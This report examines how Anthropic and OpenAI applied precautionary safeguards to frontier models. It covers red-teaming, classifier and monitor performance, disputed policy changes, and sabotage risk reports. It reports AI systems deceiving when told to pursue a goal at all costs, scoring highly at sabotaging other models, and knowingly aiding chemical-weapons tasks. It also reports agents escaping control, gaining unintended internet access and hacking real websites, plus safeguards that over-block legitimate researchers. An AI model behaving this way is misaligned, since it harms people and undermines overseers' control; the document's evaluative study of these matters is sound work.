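ASL-3 security does not cover targeted state attacks, insiders with access to the weights, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Even if these attackers would gain little from the model, they could steal the weights and pass them on to someone who would gain more. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a stolen copy would become widely available without the company noticing and acting.

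Outsiders have less evidence about security than about the classifiers. Anthropic describes its controls, certifications and simulated attacks, and says outside auditors suggested important improvements to its initial design. It does not give results comparable to the red-teaming figures, such as how far testers got in trying to steal the weights. Publishing those details could help thieves, so outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic and its auditors.

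### OpenAI's safeguards for biology

OpenAI also expects attackers to need weeks or months of access, and it also concentrates on universal jailbreaks. For ChatGPT agent, it prepared for experts as well as novices, although its definition of High covers only novices. OpenAI used several layers:

1. It trained the model to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on biology that could be either useful or dangerous. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with relevant PhDs, the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High.
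2. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology. It has a recall of 96%, meaning that it catches 96% of the biology-related content.
3. A slower monitor examines that content and decides whether it is dangerous. Its recall was 83.8% on a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version.
4. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI can ban them and, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

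OpenAI tested the last layer on two days of red-teaming traffic. Its reviewers banned every red-teamer who had been active.

As a rough estimate, the two monitors together would catch about 80% of the hardest dangerous content (0.96 × 0.838). A real attacker needs many answers, and if each request had an independent 20% chance of getting through, someone who made five requests would have a 0.03% chance of avoiding detection every time (0.2⁵). A universal jailbreak undermines this reasoning, because a strategy that gets past the monitors once will probably get past them again. The layers could also fail together if the same strategy works on both the model and the monitors.

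#### What outside testers found

Three groups attacked the safeguards before the launch:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 179 submissions | 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities, none of which overcame every layer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |

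For each of the 16 submissions, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI found ChatGPT agent more resistant than comparable models but warned that the agent depended heavily on one form of monitoring, which could become a single point of failure.

The institute's results are the most worrying, but OpenAI let the testers read its internal policy and the monitors' reasoning, which ordinary attackers can't see. The testers began by testing o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards, and their seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for more testing. The published results therefore show that OpenAI could fix the attacks it knew about, but they don't rule out that the institute could have found more.

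OpenAI changed the first layer for GPT-5. It had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse, which works poorly when a user's purpose is unclear. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes "safe-completions", a method that trains the model to give as much help as it safely can, such as a general explanation without laboratory details. OpenAI found that this made answers safer and more helpful, and the remaining failures less severe.

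### OpenAI's safeguards for cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with what it called a "layered safety stack", meant to disrupt attackers while keeping the same abilities available to defenders. The Codex product also runs the model in an isolated environment, with internet access off by default and changes limited to the user's project. This reduces accidents and the risk that malicious instructions on a website will take over the model. It does much less to stop a malicious user, who can turn on internet access or, on their own computer, run commands outside the isolated environment. OpenAI relied more on vetting users when it later released Astra.

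### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic's newest classifiers in the comparison above refuse 0.05% of ordinary queries. This barely affects most people, but the refusals fall mainly on those who work in the subjects the classifiers guard. In Anthropic's rapid-response test, the classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions before retraining and 21.5% afterwards. OpenAI accepts similar errors. On its hard test, about 35% of what the slower monitor flagged was acceptable, and red-teamers reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT agent seemed needlessly cautious.

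Fable 5 had much broader restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A user's question about their own blood test could be sent to a less capable model. Anthropic chose this because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

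In August 2026, an update reduced these diversions by about 85%. Most health and educational questions now reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Professional biologists and drug developers could gain most from the model's ability in biology, but Anthropic acknowledged that they could not yet use it for their work.

Security professionals have the same problem. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users. It also blocks many probably harmless requests to make sure it catches the harmful ones. The classifier it trained after the Amazon report flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

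Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted professionals fewer restrictions. This reduces the burden on legitimate users, but an attacker could get the same access by deceiving the company during vetting or stealing an approved customer's access key. Both companies consider this risk small because of their checks, but the red-teaming described here did not test those checks.

### A patient attacker

The tests cover much shorter periods than the threats they are meant to represent. Anthropic and OpenAI expect a dangerous project to take weeks or months. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak trial had three days, and the novices in OpenAI's trial had one hour per quiz. OpenAI nevertheless cites that trial as evidence that people cannot collect dangerous information by asking a series of individually harmless questions. An hour is too short to test this, because the danger comes from someone who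 returns many times.

Paid red-teamers also have different goals from real attackers. In Anthropic's programmes, they could collect a reward once the answers they extracted had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve a jailbreak further. They also report what they find, which an attacker would keep secret.

Sharma and colleagues tried to estimate how partial protection would affect a long project. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Imperfect safeguards could therefore still greatly reduce the risk, but the researchers offer the model only as an illustration. A patient attacker could try again after a failure or look for the missing step elsewhere.

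Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. If an attacker needs continuous help, these gaps in protection may be too short to matter much, especially if the jailbreaks also weaken the model. But Anthropic admits that someone might get a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model.

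The estimate also leaves out jailbreaks that nobody has published. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy one long before Anthropic's red-teamers discover it. The company promised to investigate any significant change in the evidence and take corrective action within 30 days, but it can act only after it learns of a problem.

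## Disputes over whether the full required safeguards were applied

Red-teaming can show how well a safeguard works, but not whether the developer applied every safeguard it had promised. Precautionary activation protects much less if the developer can shorten the list of requirements just before a release, or decide at release that one of them doesn't apply. Critics accused Anthropic of shortening its list before it released Opus 4, and OpenAI of wrongly deciding that a requirement didn't apply when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Critics also complained that OpenAI described ChatGPT agent's security too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether it met the required standard.

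### Anthropic's change to its insider rules

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard lists the kinds of thieves it should stop, including "internal employees". A footnote limits which employees count, and Anthropic rewrote that footnote about a week before it released Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), which took effect on 31 March, committed the company to mitigating "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which replaced it on 14 May, committed the company to mitigating only "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

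"Sophisticated" has an odd meaning here, because it depends on access and not on skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process the model's weights, or can request temporary access. The change works out roughly like this:

| Possible thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
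| An employee with access who acts alone | Covered | Excluded |
| An employee with access who takes a bribe from criminals or a rival company | Covered | Excluded |
| An employee working for a foreign state | Excluded only if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded |

Critics called this a quiet weakening of the security standard. It did weaken the standard, because Anthropic no longer required protection against employees who can reach the weights, the insiders best placed to steal them. The standard still covered other insiders, who are easier to defend against.

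Anthropic explained its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it worries mainly about many people getting a model without safeguards, which it thinks a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft. It also thinks the employees who could steal the weights are too few to affect the risk much. ASL-3 security also applies to models that reach AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. For those models, Anthropic expects the danger to come mostly from an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require stolen weights.

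The argument about weapons is only partly convincing. A published jailbreak would probably reach more people than a stolen model, which takes expensive computers to run. But if theft matters so little, it is hard to see why Anthropic still defends the weights against organised criminals and terrorist groups. Those groups could bribe or threaten an employee with access, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop that employee. The small number of possible thieves is not very reassuring either, since one theft would be enough.

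This reasoning does not depend on anything that happened in the six weeks between the two versions. There is no public evidence that Anthropic could not meet the old standard by launch day, though the timing raises that suspicion. Some of the controls it described at launch, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, make theft harder for insiders with access. Anthropic may have been doing more than version 2.2 required, but once it had changed the text, it never had to show that it met version 2.1.

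### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Opus 4 came out, the Obsolete newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of abandoning an older promise. Anthropic had committed in its first policy, in September 2023, "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The definition was to include the capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing those thresholds. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published those tests.

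An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated because the company had redefined ASLs in October 2024. They had previously described both models and safeguards, but now described only safeguards. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose a change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

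Anthropic had dropped the promise in version 2.1, less than eight weeks before the launch. It wrote in the changelog that the promise would add "unnecessary complexity", because capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The change was public but easy to miss. Obsolete found that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention it, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did.

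Anthropic did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4, but it had withdrawn a promise shortly before the promise came due. Obsolete's complaint is fair if it is about how much such promises are worth.

The practical effect depends on which part of the definition was missing. Anthropic had defined the CBRN-4 threshold. The lack of ASL-4 safeguards didn't make Opus 4 easier to release, because Anthropic could not have released a model that needed them. The missing tests matter more, because Anthropic had to confirm that Opus 4 was far enough below CBRN-4 and did so without first publishing which results would have caused concern.

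It is also unclear whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 in the sense of the 2023 promise, since it had applied the safeguards only as a precaution. Anthropic does not seem to have used this as a defence, and it would have been a poor one, because it would let a developer put off the next round of preparation for as long as its tests stayed inconclusive.

### ChatGPT agent's security controls

OpenAI's framework requires security controls at the High standard, as well as safeguards against misuse, for a model with High capability in biology. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it described the misuse safeguards at length and published test results for them, but it covered security in one general paragraph.

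A critic who reviews developers' safety claims objected that OpenAI never clearly said it had met the High standard for security. OpenAI wrote of "associated safeguards", which may or may not include security controls. The critic guessed that OpenAI believed it had met the standard, but thought the standard was too vague for any outsider to prove the company wrong. The critic rated OpenAI's work on the release about as highly as Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, but considered stolen weights a bigger danger than misuse of the product, and security was the thinnest part of OpenAI's account.

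OpenAI's later publications support the complaint. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, published almost seven months later, lists access control, monitoring, hardened infrastructure, limits on outbound data and internal security teams, but gives no test results for any of them. The card's security paragraph still describes protecting the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a different product. OpenAI evidently copied the text without updating it, so it tells readers very little about what the company did for either model.

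OpenAI says it published only a summary of its internal report on the cyber safeguards because the full report contains details that could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the layout of a network private, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't state plainly that it met the High standard, name the kinds of attackers it expected to stop, or say whether an outside auditor had checked.

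This shows that readers had almost no way to judge whether OpenAI's security was adequate. Anthropic was much easier to criticise because it had listed the attackers it meant to stop, so critics could compare the lists from March and May. OpenAI could have lowered its security requirements by a similar amount without anyone outside the company noticing.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

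For a model with High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework also lists safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). These safeguards apply when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model that is good at hacking could try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex as a High model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the complaint and OpenAI's response.

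OpenAI replied that the requirement also depends on long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had written in the system card that its framework was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that any High cyber model needs the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

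Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the relevant documents, wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

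OpenAI's own account makes its position harder to defend:

- It had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- It had monitored its internal use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this could not prevent harm in the way a formal Safeguards Report on internal use would require.
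- Its evidence for treating the model as High in cybersecurity included signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

If the safeguards were required, OpenAI did not have them, but whether they were required depends on a model ability that OpenAI could not measure well.

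OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not tell whether it was. It could not reliably measure the model's autonomy either, but it left the safeguards off because the model had not demonstrated that ability. By the logic of OpenAI's own canary thresholds, a failed proxy test could have ruled the ability out only if OpenAI had first set a score below which the ability must be absent, which it had not done.

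Some evidence supported OpenAI's position. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, which suggests that it struggled to work alone over many stages. OpenAI also interpreted its monitoring as a sign that the model was unlikely to misbehave, and Apollo Research found low rates of covert deception.

But Apollo also found that the model was much better at sabotage when told to attempt it, scoring 0.88 out of 1.00 at undermining other AI models, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It also did better than human specialists. These were short tasks in an isolated environment, and Apollo did not test whether the model could avoid being caught. Still, Apollo warned that the improvement may reduce confidence in arguments that a model is safe because it is incapable, which is the kind of argument OpenAI was making.

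The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI conceded that people could read the requirement their way, and it offered its narrower reading in the same document that announced the release. OpenAI may well have been right, though, about the danger from this model. After the Hugging Face breach in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

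### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Before 2026, a dispute like this could do little more than damage a company's reputation. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow frameworks explaining how they assess and prevent catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

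Under SB 53, developers write their own capability thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise them for not following them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The founder of the Midas Project called the law's requirements a very low floor, because a developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

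The state can enforce a detailed promise more easily than a vague one. As a side effect, the law gives developers a reason to write vague security sections, like OpenAI's paragraph about ChatGPT agent, unless regulators or customers press them for more detail.

Whether OpenAI violated SB 53 could depend on the meaning of the disputed phrase "in conjunction with". OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

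### Does a precautionary classification trigger every duty?

Anthropic's 2025 policy clearly imposed the same duties whether a model had crossed a capability threshold or Anthropic had merely failed to rule that out.

OpenAI's framework has no such rule, so the answer depends on what OpenAI said about the model. In the system card, it wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.3-Codex as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, writing that this was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

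OpenAI could have argued that a precautionary label doesn't bring the full set of duties. The argument has some force. If the label creates legal obligations, a company might prefer to avoid them by declaring a borderline model below the threshold. A developer that voluntarily adds a few safeguards also should not end up worse off than one that adds none.

But the case for releasing a model with inconclusive evaluations is that the safeguards would be adequate if it turned out to be dangerous. A partial set doesn't provide that assurance. If GPT-5.3-Codex really was High, the risk of misalignment inside OpenAI was the same whether or not the evidence was definitive. A developer that wants to leave out some of the required safeguards should name them before the release and explain why they are unnecessary even if the model has crossed the threshold.

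OpenAI explained itself on the day of the release, but its defence was about autonomy and did not claim that precaution reduces its duties. The question of whether precaution reduces a developer's duties therefore remains open, and a court may never need to answer it in this case.

### What regulators have done

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. By early December 2026, it had not announced a decision on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

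The Midas Project made new accusations in September. In May, OpenAI had published the document that SB 53 requires, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and promised in it to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

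OpenAI responded that its *Preparedness Framework* is the foundation of its approach. That is a weak answer on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. Anyone can check this complaint by looking for a tier in the system card, whereas the February complaint depended on a disputed phrase and an uncertain capability.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a demand for information at the end of September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

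Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed his investigation by handing over mostly public or heavily summarised material.

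These are allegations, and they concern how OpenAI tests models during development, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But the accusation that OpenAI didn't follow its own policies is similar to the Midas Project's. Bonta's choice of laws also means a state can challenge a developer's safety promises without relying on SB 53, for instance by arguing that the promises misled customers.

### The developer writes, interprets and applies the standard

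Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote its own safety standard, decided what it meant and judged whether it had been met. Anthropic changed its definition of an insider shortly before it had to certify its defences. OpenAI stated what it had meant by its framework in the same document that reported its compliance. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites Steven Adler's view that developers should not assess their own work, and adds that they also write the standards for the assessment.

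Under Anthropic's policy, if its wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and tries to clarify it in the next update. The same two people propose changes to the policy and decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release.

Anthropic's board must approve policy changes, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company must publish each new version before it takes effect. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the board had properly approved version 2.2, but would not have to assess whether it was safe for that version to leave out employees who can access the model weights.

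SB 53 lets an outside party enforce a developer's framework, and a court could reject the developer's interpretation of it. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it before the next model is ready.

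## Whether later testing settled the question

Anthropic provisionally placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold. Nine months later, it had neither ruled out nor confirmed that the model had crossed that threshold. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors. It had also stopped running the trial most likely to reduce that uncertainty, at least on its strongest models.

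### How Opus 4 became the yardstick

Since launching Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, and it uses automated tests to make the comparison. It saves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. It did not run one on Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, and reported the 2025 result for Opus 4 instead.

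By then Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 all had ASL-3 protections. Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and several older, weaker models stayed at ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on one of the long virology tasks, just short of the 80% that points to ASL-3.

Testing weaker models rather than stronger ones is a sensible use of a testing budget, because the results are more likely to change which safeguards a weaker model gets. But Anthropic now measures other models against Opus 4 without having determined whether Opus 4 itself is capable enough to need its safeguards.

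The automated scores kept rising. Opus 4 had passed 80% on only one of the two virology tasks. Sonnet 4.5 later reached 89% on the first, and Opus 4.6 reached 91% on the second. Opus 4.6 also beat the human baseline on all four sets of practical biology questions, where Opus 4 had beaten it on three. These scores make it very hard to argue that the newer models are below CBRN-3, but they don't show that a novice could use one to build a weapon, and the doubts that made the 2025 tests inconclusive all remain.

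Anthropic's wording had hardly changed by June 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5. It wrote that it would "treat" the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, its new label for help with known chemical and biological weapons. This is still a choice of safeguards, not a finding that the model has those capabilities. The distinction matters less for this model because Anthropic reports that Fable 5, built on the same model, can outperform experts on some highly complex biology tasks. Few people would now argue that Anthropic's newest models are clearly below the threshold. Whether the 2025 models were below it is still an open question, and Anthropic has little practical reason to go back and answer it.

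### OpenAI's "High" rating in biology

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5-Thinking in the summer of 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that either model warranted a High classification. The classification statement in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) no longer includes that caveat. It says the company is "continuing to treat" the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had done with GPT-5.2 Thinking, and refers readers to the GPT-5 system card for the safeguards.

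The statement in the newer card does not indicate that OpenAI had found its evidence in the meantime, since OpenAI still only "treats" the model as High. OpenAI has reached firmer conclusions in other categories. In the same card, it states that GPT-5.4 Thinking has no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement, and in August it needed only 25 days to settle whether Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. In biology, it seems to have carried the classification over from each model to the next and stopped repeating how uncertain it was.

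The same thing began to happen in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with the High cyber safeguards, and OpenAI justified the rating by pointing to its treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex a month earlier. But GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High, as discussed earlier. GPT-5.4's rating could still be correct, but the decision on GPT-5.3-Codex is poor evidence for it because that decision was itself a precaution.

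### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence about the 2025 models came from outside the system cards. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The novices attempted five harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from genetic material.

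Very few participants completed the core sequence, only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it. That is about four people against five, too few to conclude much from the comparison. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this could have been due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

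These results are relevant to Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent because the trial ran in the summer of 2025 with models of the same generation. They are mildly reassuring because the whole interval lies below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times. Anthropic had derived that limit for a real-world trial, which this trial resembles much more than a written planning exercise does.

That result does not show that the models are safe, however. Small gains compound when a project has many steps. Someone who is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of five independent steps is more than five times as likely to complete all of them. The researchers also tested novices using models from mid-2025, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the results came out.

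*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on written tasks that involved no laboratory work. Most of that advantage seems to disappear in the laboratory, which suggests that written trials like Anthropic's overstate how much a novice gains from AI. This was the best argument for revisiting the decision on Opus 4, if Anthropic had wanted to.

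### Ruling out CBRN-4

Applying a safeguard level as a precaution makes sense only if the developer can rule out the need for the level above. For a model released under ASL-3 in 2025, that meant ruling out CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state programme that already has experts.

Anthropic ruled out CBRN-4 for Opus 4, and did so again for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the automated tests were no longer much help:

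| Test for novel weapons | Result for Opus 4.6 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative engineering of harmless biological agents | 60.3% | 14% for people with PhDs |
| Six computational tasks on pathogens | Above the lower mark on all six | Above the upper mark on three |
| Processing and interpreting genetic data (Opus 4.5) | 73.2% | 62.3% for experts |
| Hard analytical problems in biology | 61.5% | 57.3% for people |
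| Experts write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | 1.8 or more rules the ability out |
| Experts write reports on novel biological workflows | Some reports worried some experts | None worried all of them |
| Two days of questioning by specialists | Faster, broader research | Few genuinely original ideas |

Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on every automated test that had one, so the case for ruling out CBRN-4 rested on the last three rows, which depend on people. The virus protocol is the strongest evidence, because the result is three times the threshold for ruling the ability out. The other two are matters of opinion, and the specialists agreed that the model was useful for speeding up research.

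Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to someone developing a novel weapon, so it could not say how the scores related to the danger. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty", a worse rating than the "very low but not negligible" it gave to known ones. It had aimed its strong classifiers at known weapons and was reluctant to extend them to novel ones because they might block a lot of valuable research. So for novel weapons, the more destructive kind, Anthropic relied almost entirely on the model's limitations.

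Anthropic's later estimates were still very uncertain. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per group. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI developers closely, thought the 5–20% estimate was far too low.

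Anthropic continued to rely on human judgement with Mythos 5.1. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers found that Anthropic's case depended mostly on the model's failure to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice during red-teaming. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May.

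#### A narrower threshold

Anthropic also changed the threshold. In February 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since 26 May, it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could complete a project that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading experts. Anthropic said the revision better matched the threat it was worried about.

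The new version is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19, while the old one required far greater damage. But it requires a model to replace an expert, which is a much higher bar than helping one. A model that specialists describe as a force multiplier arguably already helps them significantly, but it clearly doesn't replace them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two weeks after the change and judged that it had not crossed the threshold. The new definition may well be better, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz considered substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now overlook others.

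### Asking the staff about AI R&D-4

AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, raised the same problem in a different field. By February 2026, the tests for it were too easy. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out the ability if the score had been below 0.6. However, the model solved only about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of a public software-engineering test.

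Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether, with better supporting software, Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None thought so. They said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

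The answers are informative because these people used the model for real work and could name what it lacked. As a way of ruling out a threshold, though, the survey is weak:

- Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would have answered no. A 40% chance is a long way from ruling something out.
- Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed without making a unanimous result surprising (0.83¹⁶ is about 5%).
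- Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of the model.
- They all worked for the company that wanted to release it.

METR, which evaluates AI models, examined this part of the risk report with access to some non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic based its conclusion, and therefore its risk rating, mainly on the survey, because Opus 4.6 had reached the limit of what most of the other tests could measure. Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, but it had no convincing way to demonstrate this.

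### Sabotage risk reports

Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty. Opus 4.6 already had the ASL-3 security that the AI R&D-4 threshold required. The threshold also required a written case on misaligned goals. In its place, Anthropic had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This was in effect precautionary activation, since Anthropic would do roughly what the threshold required while maintaining that no model had reached it.

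It had already tried the format. For Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the situation in early summer 2025, it let METR and an internal review team read the passages it removed from the public version. It published the report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The argument that the model has no dangerous, consistent goals of its own has four parts:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are unlikely to produce such goals.
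2. Tests, simulated scenarios and monitoring found no sign of them.
3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from those tests.
4. It has little ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, or to carry out long projects unaided.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that in some of Anthropic's tests where the model operated a computer, it knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. When told to pursue one narrow goal at all costs, it also seemed more willing than earlier models to deceive others.

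The third and fourth parts of the argument are claims about what the model cannot do. Anthropic therefore still has to measure capabilities when it writes a sabotage report, though the argument rests on more kinds of evidence. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz found those two parts convincing for Opus 4.6 and the strongest in the report, but expected them to fail as models improve.

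Anthropic's confidence did fall within six months. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

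### Version 3 of the policy

By then, Anthropic had abandoned the scheme under which it had activated ASL-3. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, requires arguments that the risk is low instead of fixed lists of controls. Anthropic had found its thresholds so ambiguous in practice that it said it could not specify in advance which evaluations would settle whether a model had crossed one, or exactly which safeguards each level would need.

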